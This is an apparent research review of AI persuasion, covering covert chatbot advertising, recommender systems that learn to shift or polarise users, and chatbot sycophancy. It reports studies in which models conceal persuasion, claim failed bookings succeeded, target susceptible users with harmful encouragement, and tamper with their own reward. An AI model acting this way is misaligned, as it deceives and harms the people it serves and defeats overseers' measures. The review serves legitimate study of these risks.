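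It is less certain that more capable persuasive AI would rely mainly on mechanisms researchers have already found. A dark pattern on a website is a fixed design, such as a grey button, that thousands of visitors see, so a researcher can take a screenshot of it and a regulator can name it in a ban. Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement in a case over how it enrolled people in Prime and how hard it made cancelling.

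A chatbot can tailor its approach to each person. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for quick weeknight recipes and may therefore be a working parent. A chatbot selling meal kits could talk to this person about tired evenings and to someone else about building muscle. The conversations would all differ, and outsiders would see few of them.

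New wording can express an old tactic, though. Salvi and colleagues used just eleven categories to describe how the five models promoted books in about 1,200 conversations. Together with measures of writing style, these categories statistically accounted for over 90% of the gap between open and covert persuasion. A list of tactics could therefore stay useful if it named kinds of influence, such as disparaging the alternatives, rather than particular phrases or screen layouts. But the researchers developed the categories for these models, so the good fit is unsurprising. Stronger evidence would be the same list fitting a later, more capable model.

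The mix of tactics was also easy to change, since it took only new instructions and no retraining. Without the instruction to be subtle, flat descriptions were 42 points more common for the other books than for the sponsored ones. With that instruction, the difference was 8 points. A ban on lopsided descriptions would have caught most of the open sales talk but little of the covert kind, which still worked.

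Remedies that don't depend on recognising a tactic look more promising. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table leaves less room to praise one product at length and dismiss the rest in a line, but a more capable model might still choose columns that favour the sponsor. A separate payment step also works no matter what brought the customer there. But in the experiment by Zac and colleagues, the payment page was neutral and the website made no further attempt to persuade anyone, whereas a chatbot could keep trying to persuade a customer who hesitated.

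### Whether backlash would restrain a subtler persuader

People who resent pressure might leave a manipulative system. Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive design put people in a bad mood, which is some evidence for this. De Freitas and colleagues tested the idea on companion apps by showing 1,137 people a short exchange that ended in one of the six farewells. On a 100-point scale of intention to quit the app, the grab by the arm scored 74 and pleading scored 70. The teaser, which had been by far the most effective at keeping people in the chat, provoked no measurable backlash. It scored 43 and a plain goodbye scored 46, a difference that could be due to chance.

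People rated the teaser as more manipulative than the plain goodbye but apparently did not mind. They read it only once, though, and a companion that used one every evening might soon annoy them. Still, backlash seems to restrain clumsy persuaders more than effective ones, and it could even make persuaders subtler. A company that drops whatever makes customers cancel will keep the manipulation they tolerate, and so will a model trained on those cancellations.

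Backlash can also come later, when people find out how they were persuaded. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored, then let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead. In each group, between 30% and 39% had initially kept the book. That share fell by about 5 points in each of the three groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, so most of those who had kept the book still wanted it. People would presumably be more upset to discover that a trusted companion had been steering them for a year. But these participants found out because the researchers told them, and a covert persuader's customers may never find out.

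Compared with the chatbot that merely showed sponsored books first, open persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points and covert persuasion by 13.8, so concealment lost about 60% of the gain. If the most effective parts of a sales pitch are also the ones people notice, a more capable model would face much the same trade-off. If today's models are just not very good at being discreet, the gap will shrink as they improve. Researchers could help settle this by repeating the experiment with each new generation of models and checking whether covert persuasion catches up.

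## Recommender systems and influence learned without intent

Unlike the chatbots that sold sponsored books, a recommender system normally has no instructions to persuade, but it may still learn to change people if that makes them click more. So far, the evidence that systems learn to do this comes from simulations. Field experiments on real feeds have instead measured how much changing the ranking alters users' political attitudes, and have mostly found small effects or none.

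### The user as a state

The simplest recommender treats a person's tastes as fixed. It estimates the chance of a click on each item and shows the item with the highest. A more realistic model treats the user as a state, which means everything about the person at a given moment that affects their response, such as interests, opinions, mood and habits. A recommendation then earns clicks now and may also alter the state that determines later clicks:

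clicks now = g(current state, item shown)

next state = f(current state, item shown)

A system with a one-step objective uses only the first equation. A system with a multi-step objective maximises a total over several rounds,

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the number of clicks in the first round, r₂ the number in the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later clicks count. If γ is 0, only the current round matters.

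Suppose item A gets an average of 0.5 clicks each time the system shows it. Item B averages only 0.3 the first time, but seeing it makes the user want more like it, so it averages 0.9 in every later round.

| Item shown every time | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

A system that looks one round ahead shows A, while one that adds up rewards over three rounds shows B. The second system still shows B with a discount factor γ of 0.4, which makes each round's reward count 40% as much as the previous round's.

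The arithmetic is the same whether B introduces someone to jazz or to videos about a rigged election. The system can learn to recommend B without any concept of taste, as long as it tries B often enough for training to connect the early recommendation with the later clicks.

A one-step system can also change tastes, but only by accident. If B had scored 0.6 in the first round, the system would have shown it for the immediate clicks and shifted the user's tastes anyway. It would not show an item that gets fewer clicks now so that the user clicks more later.

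### Incentives that training can reveal

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough ability and training, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. In the toy example, the incentive to show B is present on any platform people return to, but one-step training should keep it hidden.

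An agent trained only on immediate results can still learn to act in ways that improve its later results. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in that round and raised it by a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues trained agents only on the current round's score, which favors defecting, and under ordinary training the agents learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large populations then often cooperated, even though the scoring had not changed. One likely reason is that learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra point when the procedure compared scores, so it copied them.

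A platform might do something similar by hand if it trains several one-step recommenders and keeps whichever has the most returning users after a month. It would then be selecting for long-term effects that none of the recommenders was built to produce. Training recommenders only on immediate results is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Showing an article increased a simulated user's interest in its topic, and users came back less often if they disliked what they saw. The recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks, and it could raise its score by predicting better, by making users' interests more predictable, or by driving away users whose clicks it predicted badly. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed sooner.

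Driving moderate users away can make an audience look more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind. Anyone who surveyed only the remaining users would easily mistake this for persuasion.

The drift also depended on the recommender's accuracy. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above that. A researcher who tested only weak recommenders would have concluded that the method was safe, or even protective. But the simulation had influence built in, so it shows that a training method can amplify such influence, not that real news services have it.

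### Simulated users who change

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender manipulating people's opinions or preferences to gain more engagement later. The paper traces tampering to a causal path in which a recommendation changes a user's hidden interests, the interests change later clicks, and the clicks become reward. It calls tampering learnable if the system can gain reward along this path. It says a system exploits tampering if it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on interests.

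Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three sources of political articles. Each user received 30 recommendations. The strongly left-wing user clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on other articles 10% of the time. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more partisan, and they built this effect into the simulation, so showing a left-wing user right-wing articles made that user keener on left-wing ones.

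The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each choice. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes with left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use this strategy on the centrist user, since nothing it showed could change that user. The second quarter is hard to explain as a side effect of showing people what they like, because the system was giving up clicks.

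The polarising strategy earned about as much reward, though, as a crude alternative that picked articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best. The Q-learning system still kept learning the polarising strategy when it was retrained, so the existence of a less harmful strategy with a similar reward was no protection. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their environment was far simpler than an industrial recommender and reveals little about how tampering would look in practice.

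Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure and prevent changes that recommenders cause in users' tastes. In their model, a list of numbers u describes a user's tastes and a list x describes an item. Engagement is u·x, which is high when the two match. To detect a shift, they scored the chosen items again using the user's original tastes. If the items score well under the new tastes but poorly under the original ones, the recommender may have changed the user instead of serving them.

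People's tastes also change for good reasons, so a system that froze them would be no improvement. Carroll and colleagues simulated how tastes would develop under random recommendations, as a rough stand-in for natural change, and also scored the chosen items by those tastes. They then trained a recommender to do well on all three scores.

| Simulated recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by "natural" tastes |
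|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Multi-step | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Multi-step, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary multi-step system got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had no value by their original tastes. The one-step system also shifted tastes, though less. Training on all three scores largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept.

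These results also come from a simulation designed to produce the problem. Users in some regions of it clicked more predictably, so the recommender was rewarded for moving users there. Carroll and colleagues say that real settings may not reward manipulation in this way and that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice.

Using the method on real people would also require a model of how their tastes change, learned from past behaviour. When Carroll and colleagues used such a model in place of the true rules of their simulation, the safer recommender still ranked above the manipulative one, but the manipulative one looked better than it was. A stronger optimiser would have more chances to find harmful recommendations that the model wrongly rates as harmless.

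A recommender system can increase polarisation without planning ahead. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a model with controlled experiments on rankings that favour items with more engagement. Rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together increased polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme content. A feedback loop in which clicks raise an item's position and the higher position brings more clicks may be enough to produce these effects.

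### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics and Meta staff ran on 23,377 consenting Facebook users during the 2020 American election. For three months, the researchers pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a participant's politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, against 53.7% in the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Early predictions about filter bubbles implied that participants would become more moderate.

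*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports a companion experiment that moved users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Other experiments in the project removed reshared posts or political advertising, again without a detectable effect on attitudes.

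The null result from Nyhan and colleagues rules out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically differ from the average. Politics was also a small part of what people saw, with civic content making up 6.9% of the median user's feed.

Removing an influence can also have no effect even if introducing it had a large one. In the toy example, a user who has already acquired a taste for B will not lose it just because the system starts showing A. Participants had likewise often used Facebook for years before anyone changed their feeds.

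### Experiments on X and across platforms

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of turning X's ranked feed on and off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party allegiance.

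The people who switched to the ranked feed had begun to follow more conservative activists. In a subsample whose feeds the researchers could inspect, even the chronological feeds of people exposed to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. In the user-as-state model, the list of accounts a person follows is part of the state. The algorithm changed this list, which still affected what people saw when the algorithm was off. This may help explain the null results on Facebook. But the positive result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves, and they may differ from other users in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure.

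In PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, described the effects as small by the usual conventions but pointed out that they appeared after just seven weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years. Several years of use would not necessarily produce many times the effect, because people might stop changing once their feeds and follow lists settle.

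Researchers can also change a ranking without the platform's help, using a browser extension that rearranges posts before the user sees them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts down X feeds. After ten days, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party had narrowed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

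Stray and colleagues then tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 election. Some of the rankings promoted constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable and politically varied sources. Together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the warmth gap by about 1.5 points. The two most effective rankings each reduced the index by just over 0.04 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences online.

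An average effect of 0.027 is less than a quarter of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so the two studies are compatible. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the long-term rise in American polarisation, which has averaged about 0.6 points a year. Their experiment could not test what would happen if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, but they expect the effect would be larger, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and writers and politicians would adapt to what the platform promoted.

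The alternative rankings cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. If X's algorithm was meant to maximise time on the site, it was not doing that very well. A better optimiser might find ways to hold attention that the existing one missed, and some of these might also change the users themselves. The influence of present feeds is therefore a poor guide to how much influence a more capable system could have.

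### The question that field experiments have not tested

None of these experiments shows that a recommender has learned to change its users. To show that, researchers would have to compare a working system with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change people's interests, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. The field experiments compared one feed with another, which shows how a feed affects people but not why the system produces it.

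X's conservative shift has at least three possible explanations. The algorithm may simply promote posts that get immediate reactions; posts in the ranked feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. The company may have made choices that favoured certain content. Or training may have favoured changes in users that improve the algorithm's results later. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences are less likely to be the whole explanation. That finding does not distinguish between the pursuit of immediate reactions and a learned long-term strategy.

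The simulations and surveys also measured different outcomes. In the simulations, users changed what they would click on, whereas the surveys mostly asked about parties and policies. A recommender could give someone a very profitable habit, such as watching short videos in bed, without changing their answers about politics. Small political effects are therefore little evidence about whether platforms have changed people's habits. Nor do the simulations show much about whether platforms have changed people's politics.

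### Whether better recommenders would help align stronger AI

In 2019, before most of this evidence existed, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that aligning recommenders with what people value would also help with aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a much more capable kind of AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. They wanted recommenders to suggest what users would choose if they had more information and time to reflect, instead of what they click on in the moment.

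Vendrov and Nixon argued that the two problems share technical parts. Both kinds of system have to learn values from limited human feedback, explain themselves to people and resist manipulation. Recommenders already face attacks from intelligence agencies and from companies gaming search results, and they have vast numbers of users, so researchers could find out quickly which ideas work. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1–10% of the problem for AGI. They could also imagine the figure being 0.1% or 90%, and Vendrov had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

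AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the post had hardly shown that recommenders were doing harm. Some of its links were to news articles, and a paper on phones and reduced mental capacity gave no reason to blame recommenders rather than, for example, email. Shah argued that without a specific problem to fix, nobody could be confident that a given change would help rather than hurt, and that anyone whose real aim was to align AGI should probably work on that directly.

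In 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative", but said that their main argument did not depend heavily on it. They were partly right, because engineers can practise learning from human feedback on a system that harms nobody. But they can learn quickly only if they can tell whether a change has worked. A reader who worked on Netflix's recommender objected that they did not know how to measure whether it was aligned with users' interests, and so could not tell whether they were making progress. The later field experiments support this concern. Detecting a change of 0.027 standard deviations took thousands of participants and six months, and the less polarised users reported slightly worse experiences.

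The two sides also disagreed about how similar the systems are. Vendrov said that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning could carry out new sequences of actions towards a goal. Shah thought that most such systems just repeated what had worked before. The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans partly supports both views. Its recommender applied the same strategy of testing, polarising and satisfying to users who had not appeared in its training. But it had learned that strategy by trial and error in a tiny world with three sources, which is far from making plans in an unfamiliar situation.

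One of Shah's examples unintentionally strengthens the case for an overlap. A company might train a reward model on people's considered judgements about posts. If there were too few judgements, the model could give high scores to harmful posts unlike any in its training data. Developers who use reward models to train chatbots face the same problem, so a good solution for recommenders might well help them too.

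### False confidence

Vendrov and Nixon identified a way their proposal could backfire. If recommenders became visibly helpful and trustworthy, people might become less sceptical of AI and give it more power. If the methods behind the improvement stopped working above some level of capability, the overall risk could rise despite the technical progress.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to influence users by context swapping, which moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it does not benefit from its own earlier influence. This reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its ordinary level in the simple tests. It did not work well in the toy news service, even though that system was only slightly more complicated and far from superhuman.

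A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post suggested that researchers fix recommenders with methods they also expect to work on more advanced systems, even if a simpler fix would arrive sooner. This is sensible, but it requires knowing in advance which methods those are. Researchers can at least test a remedy on successively stronger recommenders and watch for the point where it begins to fail. These tests would not prove that the remedy works on the next, stronger recommender, but they would be less likely than a single success to create a false sense of security.

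### The incentive carries over better than the effect

A recommender has an incentive to change its users only if recommendations affect people's later state, that state affects the reward, and training or selection gives credit for the later reward. None of these conditions depends on how capable the system is, so a far more capable recommender with the same objective would have the same incentive. This part of the research therefore carries over as a prediction about what training will tend to favour.

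A recommender with an incentive to change people may not act on it. A more capable one might be better at changing people, but also better at finding things they already enjoy. Kasirzadeh and Evans' result is a reason not to rely on the system choosing the harmless option, because their system settled on polarising people when a harmless strategy worked about as well. It is unknown how often this would happen outside such a small simulation.

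The measured effects transfer much less well. The shifts of 0.12 standard deviations on X in 2023 and 0.027 across three platforms a year later came from particular algorithms rearranging posts that other people had written. A system that could write its own posts for each reader, or hold a conversation with them, would have means of influence that those experiments did not include. Its influence could therefore exceed what the null results suggest, but extrapolating from the positive results to a large effect would be unjustified.

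Remedies that remove one of the three conditions are the most likely to keep working as systems become more capable. For example, a company could stop rewarding its systems for long-term engagement, but it would also have to stop using long-term engagement to choose between them. Penalizing a system for changing people is less reliable, because the penalty depends on a model of how people would have changed without the system's influence. The three conditions can also hold for a chatbot trained on its users' approval, if pleasing a user now makes that user easier to please later.

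## Chatbot sycophancy and whether it grows into worse behaviour

A chatbot can learn flattery without planning ahead. If training rewards each answer by how much people like it, and people like agreement, the model will learn to agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this process in the data and models behind Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic.

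### How approval produces flattery

Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on these choices. If the raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn that preference along with their preference for clarity and accuracy, and reinforcement learning will shift the chatbot's answers to match.

Sharma and colleagues studied what raters liked by having GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

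A small bias in the ratings can still change a model's behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the reward, measured on the model before this stage of training. If every answer either agrees or does not,

covariance = p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing)

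where p is the share of answers that agree. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its answers, and these score 0.6 on average while the rest score 0.5. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021. It is positive, so training will at first make the model endorse the mistake more often. How far this goes depends on how hard the developer optimises. If raters prefer the more flattering of two answers 55% of the time, a procedure that always keeps the higher-scoring answer may choose it every time.

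Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they did not hold these beliefs themselves. A more capable model could make this worse by writing better defences of mistakes that raters cannot check.

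However, reinforcement learning was only part of the explanation. It increased some forms of sycophancy in Claude 2 but not others, and the model was already sycophantic when this training began.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

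The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause. Willison (2025), a technology blogger, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

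The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' approval. That approval was poor evidence of safety because the model had been learning to win it.

A few changes in post-training made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, so the increase did not require a new generation of model.

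### Other sources of sycophancy

Later work suggests that human approval is only one source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

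This does not completely rule out human approval as a cause. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models trained on preferences, so the small models may have picked up the habit from them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar route, in which a model picks up unwanted behaviour from a "teacher" model whose answers it is trained on. Yang and colleagues also caution that their results may not hold for larger models.

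Human raters also prefer agreement less strongly and less consistently than the simple story implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings. In Anthropic's, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a set of ratings from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made mistaken moral claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

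AI raters can introduce sycophancy as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model on criteria for 20 values and, separately, on criteria for the opposite of each. Training on the original values led to 3 points more inappropriate agreement on average than training on their opposites, and the gap was still growing when training stopped. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

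### How sycophantic recent models are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to tempt a chatbot into agreeing when it should not. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some Claude models had rates close to zero, so a capable chatbot need not be sycophantic, at least by this measure. This result counts against the claim that the conflict between sycophancy and accuracy gets worse as models get smarter, which appears in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit their training rewards.

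Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by 7 points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were reacting to the match between the profile and the message. The users and their profiles were artificial, and the rates do not show how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use. But the results suggest that testing a chatbot without information about its user may underestimate the behaviour in one that stores months of conversation.

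### Effects on users' judgement

Cheng and colleagues found smaller effects in live chats about real conflicts than in experiments with imagined ones. In two of the imagined-conflict experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. The flattering reply made them 62% more convinced they were right in one experiment and 43% more in the other, and made them 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those with an unflattering adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with a flattering one.

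Participants who believed a machine had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but the reply had much the same effect on both groups' judgement.

In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval. They had no neutral group, partly because people often read neutral replies as agreement, so the differences combine the effects of flattery and disapproval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), compared with people who had no chat, those who talked to an ordinary chatbot moved slightly away from their first leaning, while those who talked to a more sycophantic one did not shift significantly. This suggests that some of the harm may come from losing a correction that people would otherwise have received.

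Sycophantic AI also appears to make people more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident, according to a 2025 paper by Rathje and colleagues cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026).

The evidence on dependence is weaker. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues said they were 13% more likely to return to the flattering chatbot with similar questions, but they stated this intention after a single exchange. Researchers would need to observe people for weeks or months to see whether they come to rely on such a chatbot.

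### Delusional spirals

Some of the worst reported harm from chatbots has come from long use. In a delusional spiral, a person becomes dangerously confident in an outlandish belief over many conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A group called the Human Line Project has collected almost 300 such cases. These cases can't show how common spirals are, or what would have happened to these people without a chatbot.

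Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether flattery could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Their simulated user starts out 50% sure of a false statement. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, chosen at random with probabilities that match their current belief, and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot reports true evidence at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user voiced, making it up if necessary.

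Each report is weak evidence, because a true report points the right way only 60% of the time. A user who trusts the chatbot updates by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × 0.6/0.4 = old odds × 1.5

Each report for the belief multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each report against it divides them by 1.5. Going from even odds to 99% certainty (odds of 99 to 1) takes 12 more reports for the belief than against it, since 1.5¹² is about 130. A user who happens to voice the false belief a few times gets support for it, becomes more likely to voice it again, and so gets more support.

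When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users reached that certainty significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user about flattery made these spirals rarer but did not eliminate them.

The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other sources of evidence, which makes a delusional spiral more likely. This may accurately describe someone who has cut ties with their family, but it exaggerates the danger to most people. The simulation shows that flattery can produce delusion without any flaw in the user's reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

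*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots in real conversations attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by telling someone that their idea could become intellectual property worth billions. The logs have no comparison group of users who talked to the same chatbots without becoming delusional.

### Targeting the susceptible

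In a spiral, harm builds up in the user, so a mild failure can become serious even if the chatbot's behaviour stays the same. The model's behaviour may also get worse with more training on approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. They trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models.

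| Simulated setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking travel | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

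The model had behaved well in most of these situations before training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned it.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Notes about these users implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while notes about the others implied they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also do this when the notes did not describe the users as gullible.

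This happens because the rewards favour a model that can tell which users approve of encouragement. Such a model pleases every user, while one that encourages nobody loses the approval of 2% and one that encourages everybody loses the approval of 98%.

Such targeting is hard to detect with averages. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase after training, and showed no difference at all when 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

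The simulated users were programmed to reward bad behaviour, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that this matters less given the targeting result, because a model could learn bad behaviour from a few such users among millions. That is plausible, but real ratings are noisy, and a company may receive too few from susceptible users for a model to learn the pattern. The experiments also covered only one or two exchanges. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to show whether longer conversations would lead to worse manipulation.

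OpenAI's update five months later was a partial real-world check on these results. The company added the same kind of rating to its training, and its chatbot became more willing to encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out susceptible users, but it relied on aggregate measures, which are poorly suited to detecting such targeting.

The models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested showed a milder form of adjustment. They agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user signalled an unwillingness to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user was open to it. People make similar allowances for touchy coworkers, so this alone is not evidence of exploitation, but it does show that the models already respond to the kind of cue that targeting would require.

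### Whether one bad habit leads to another

Williams and colleagues kept rewarding the harmful behaviour they found, while Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, asked whether a model that learns sycophancy will go on to reward tampering, or interfering with how its own reward is calculated. Williams and colleagues note that the experiment relied on a carefully designed sequence of training tasks and that the serious behaviour appeared only in very rare cases. The experiment is therefore evidence that sycophancy can lead to reward tampering, but it cannot show how often ordinary training would cause this. Rarity is also less reassuring during training than afterwards, because if a model gets a high reward for tampering once, further training will make tampering more common.

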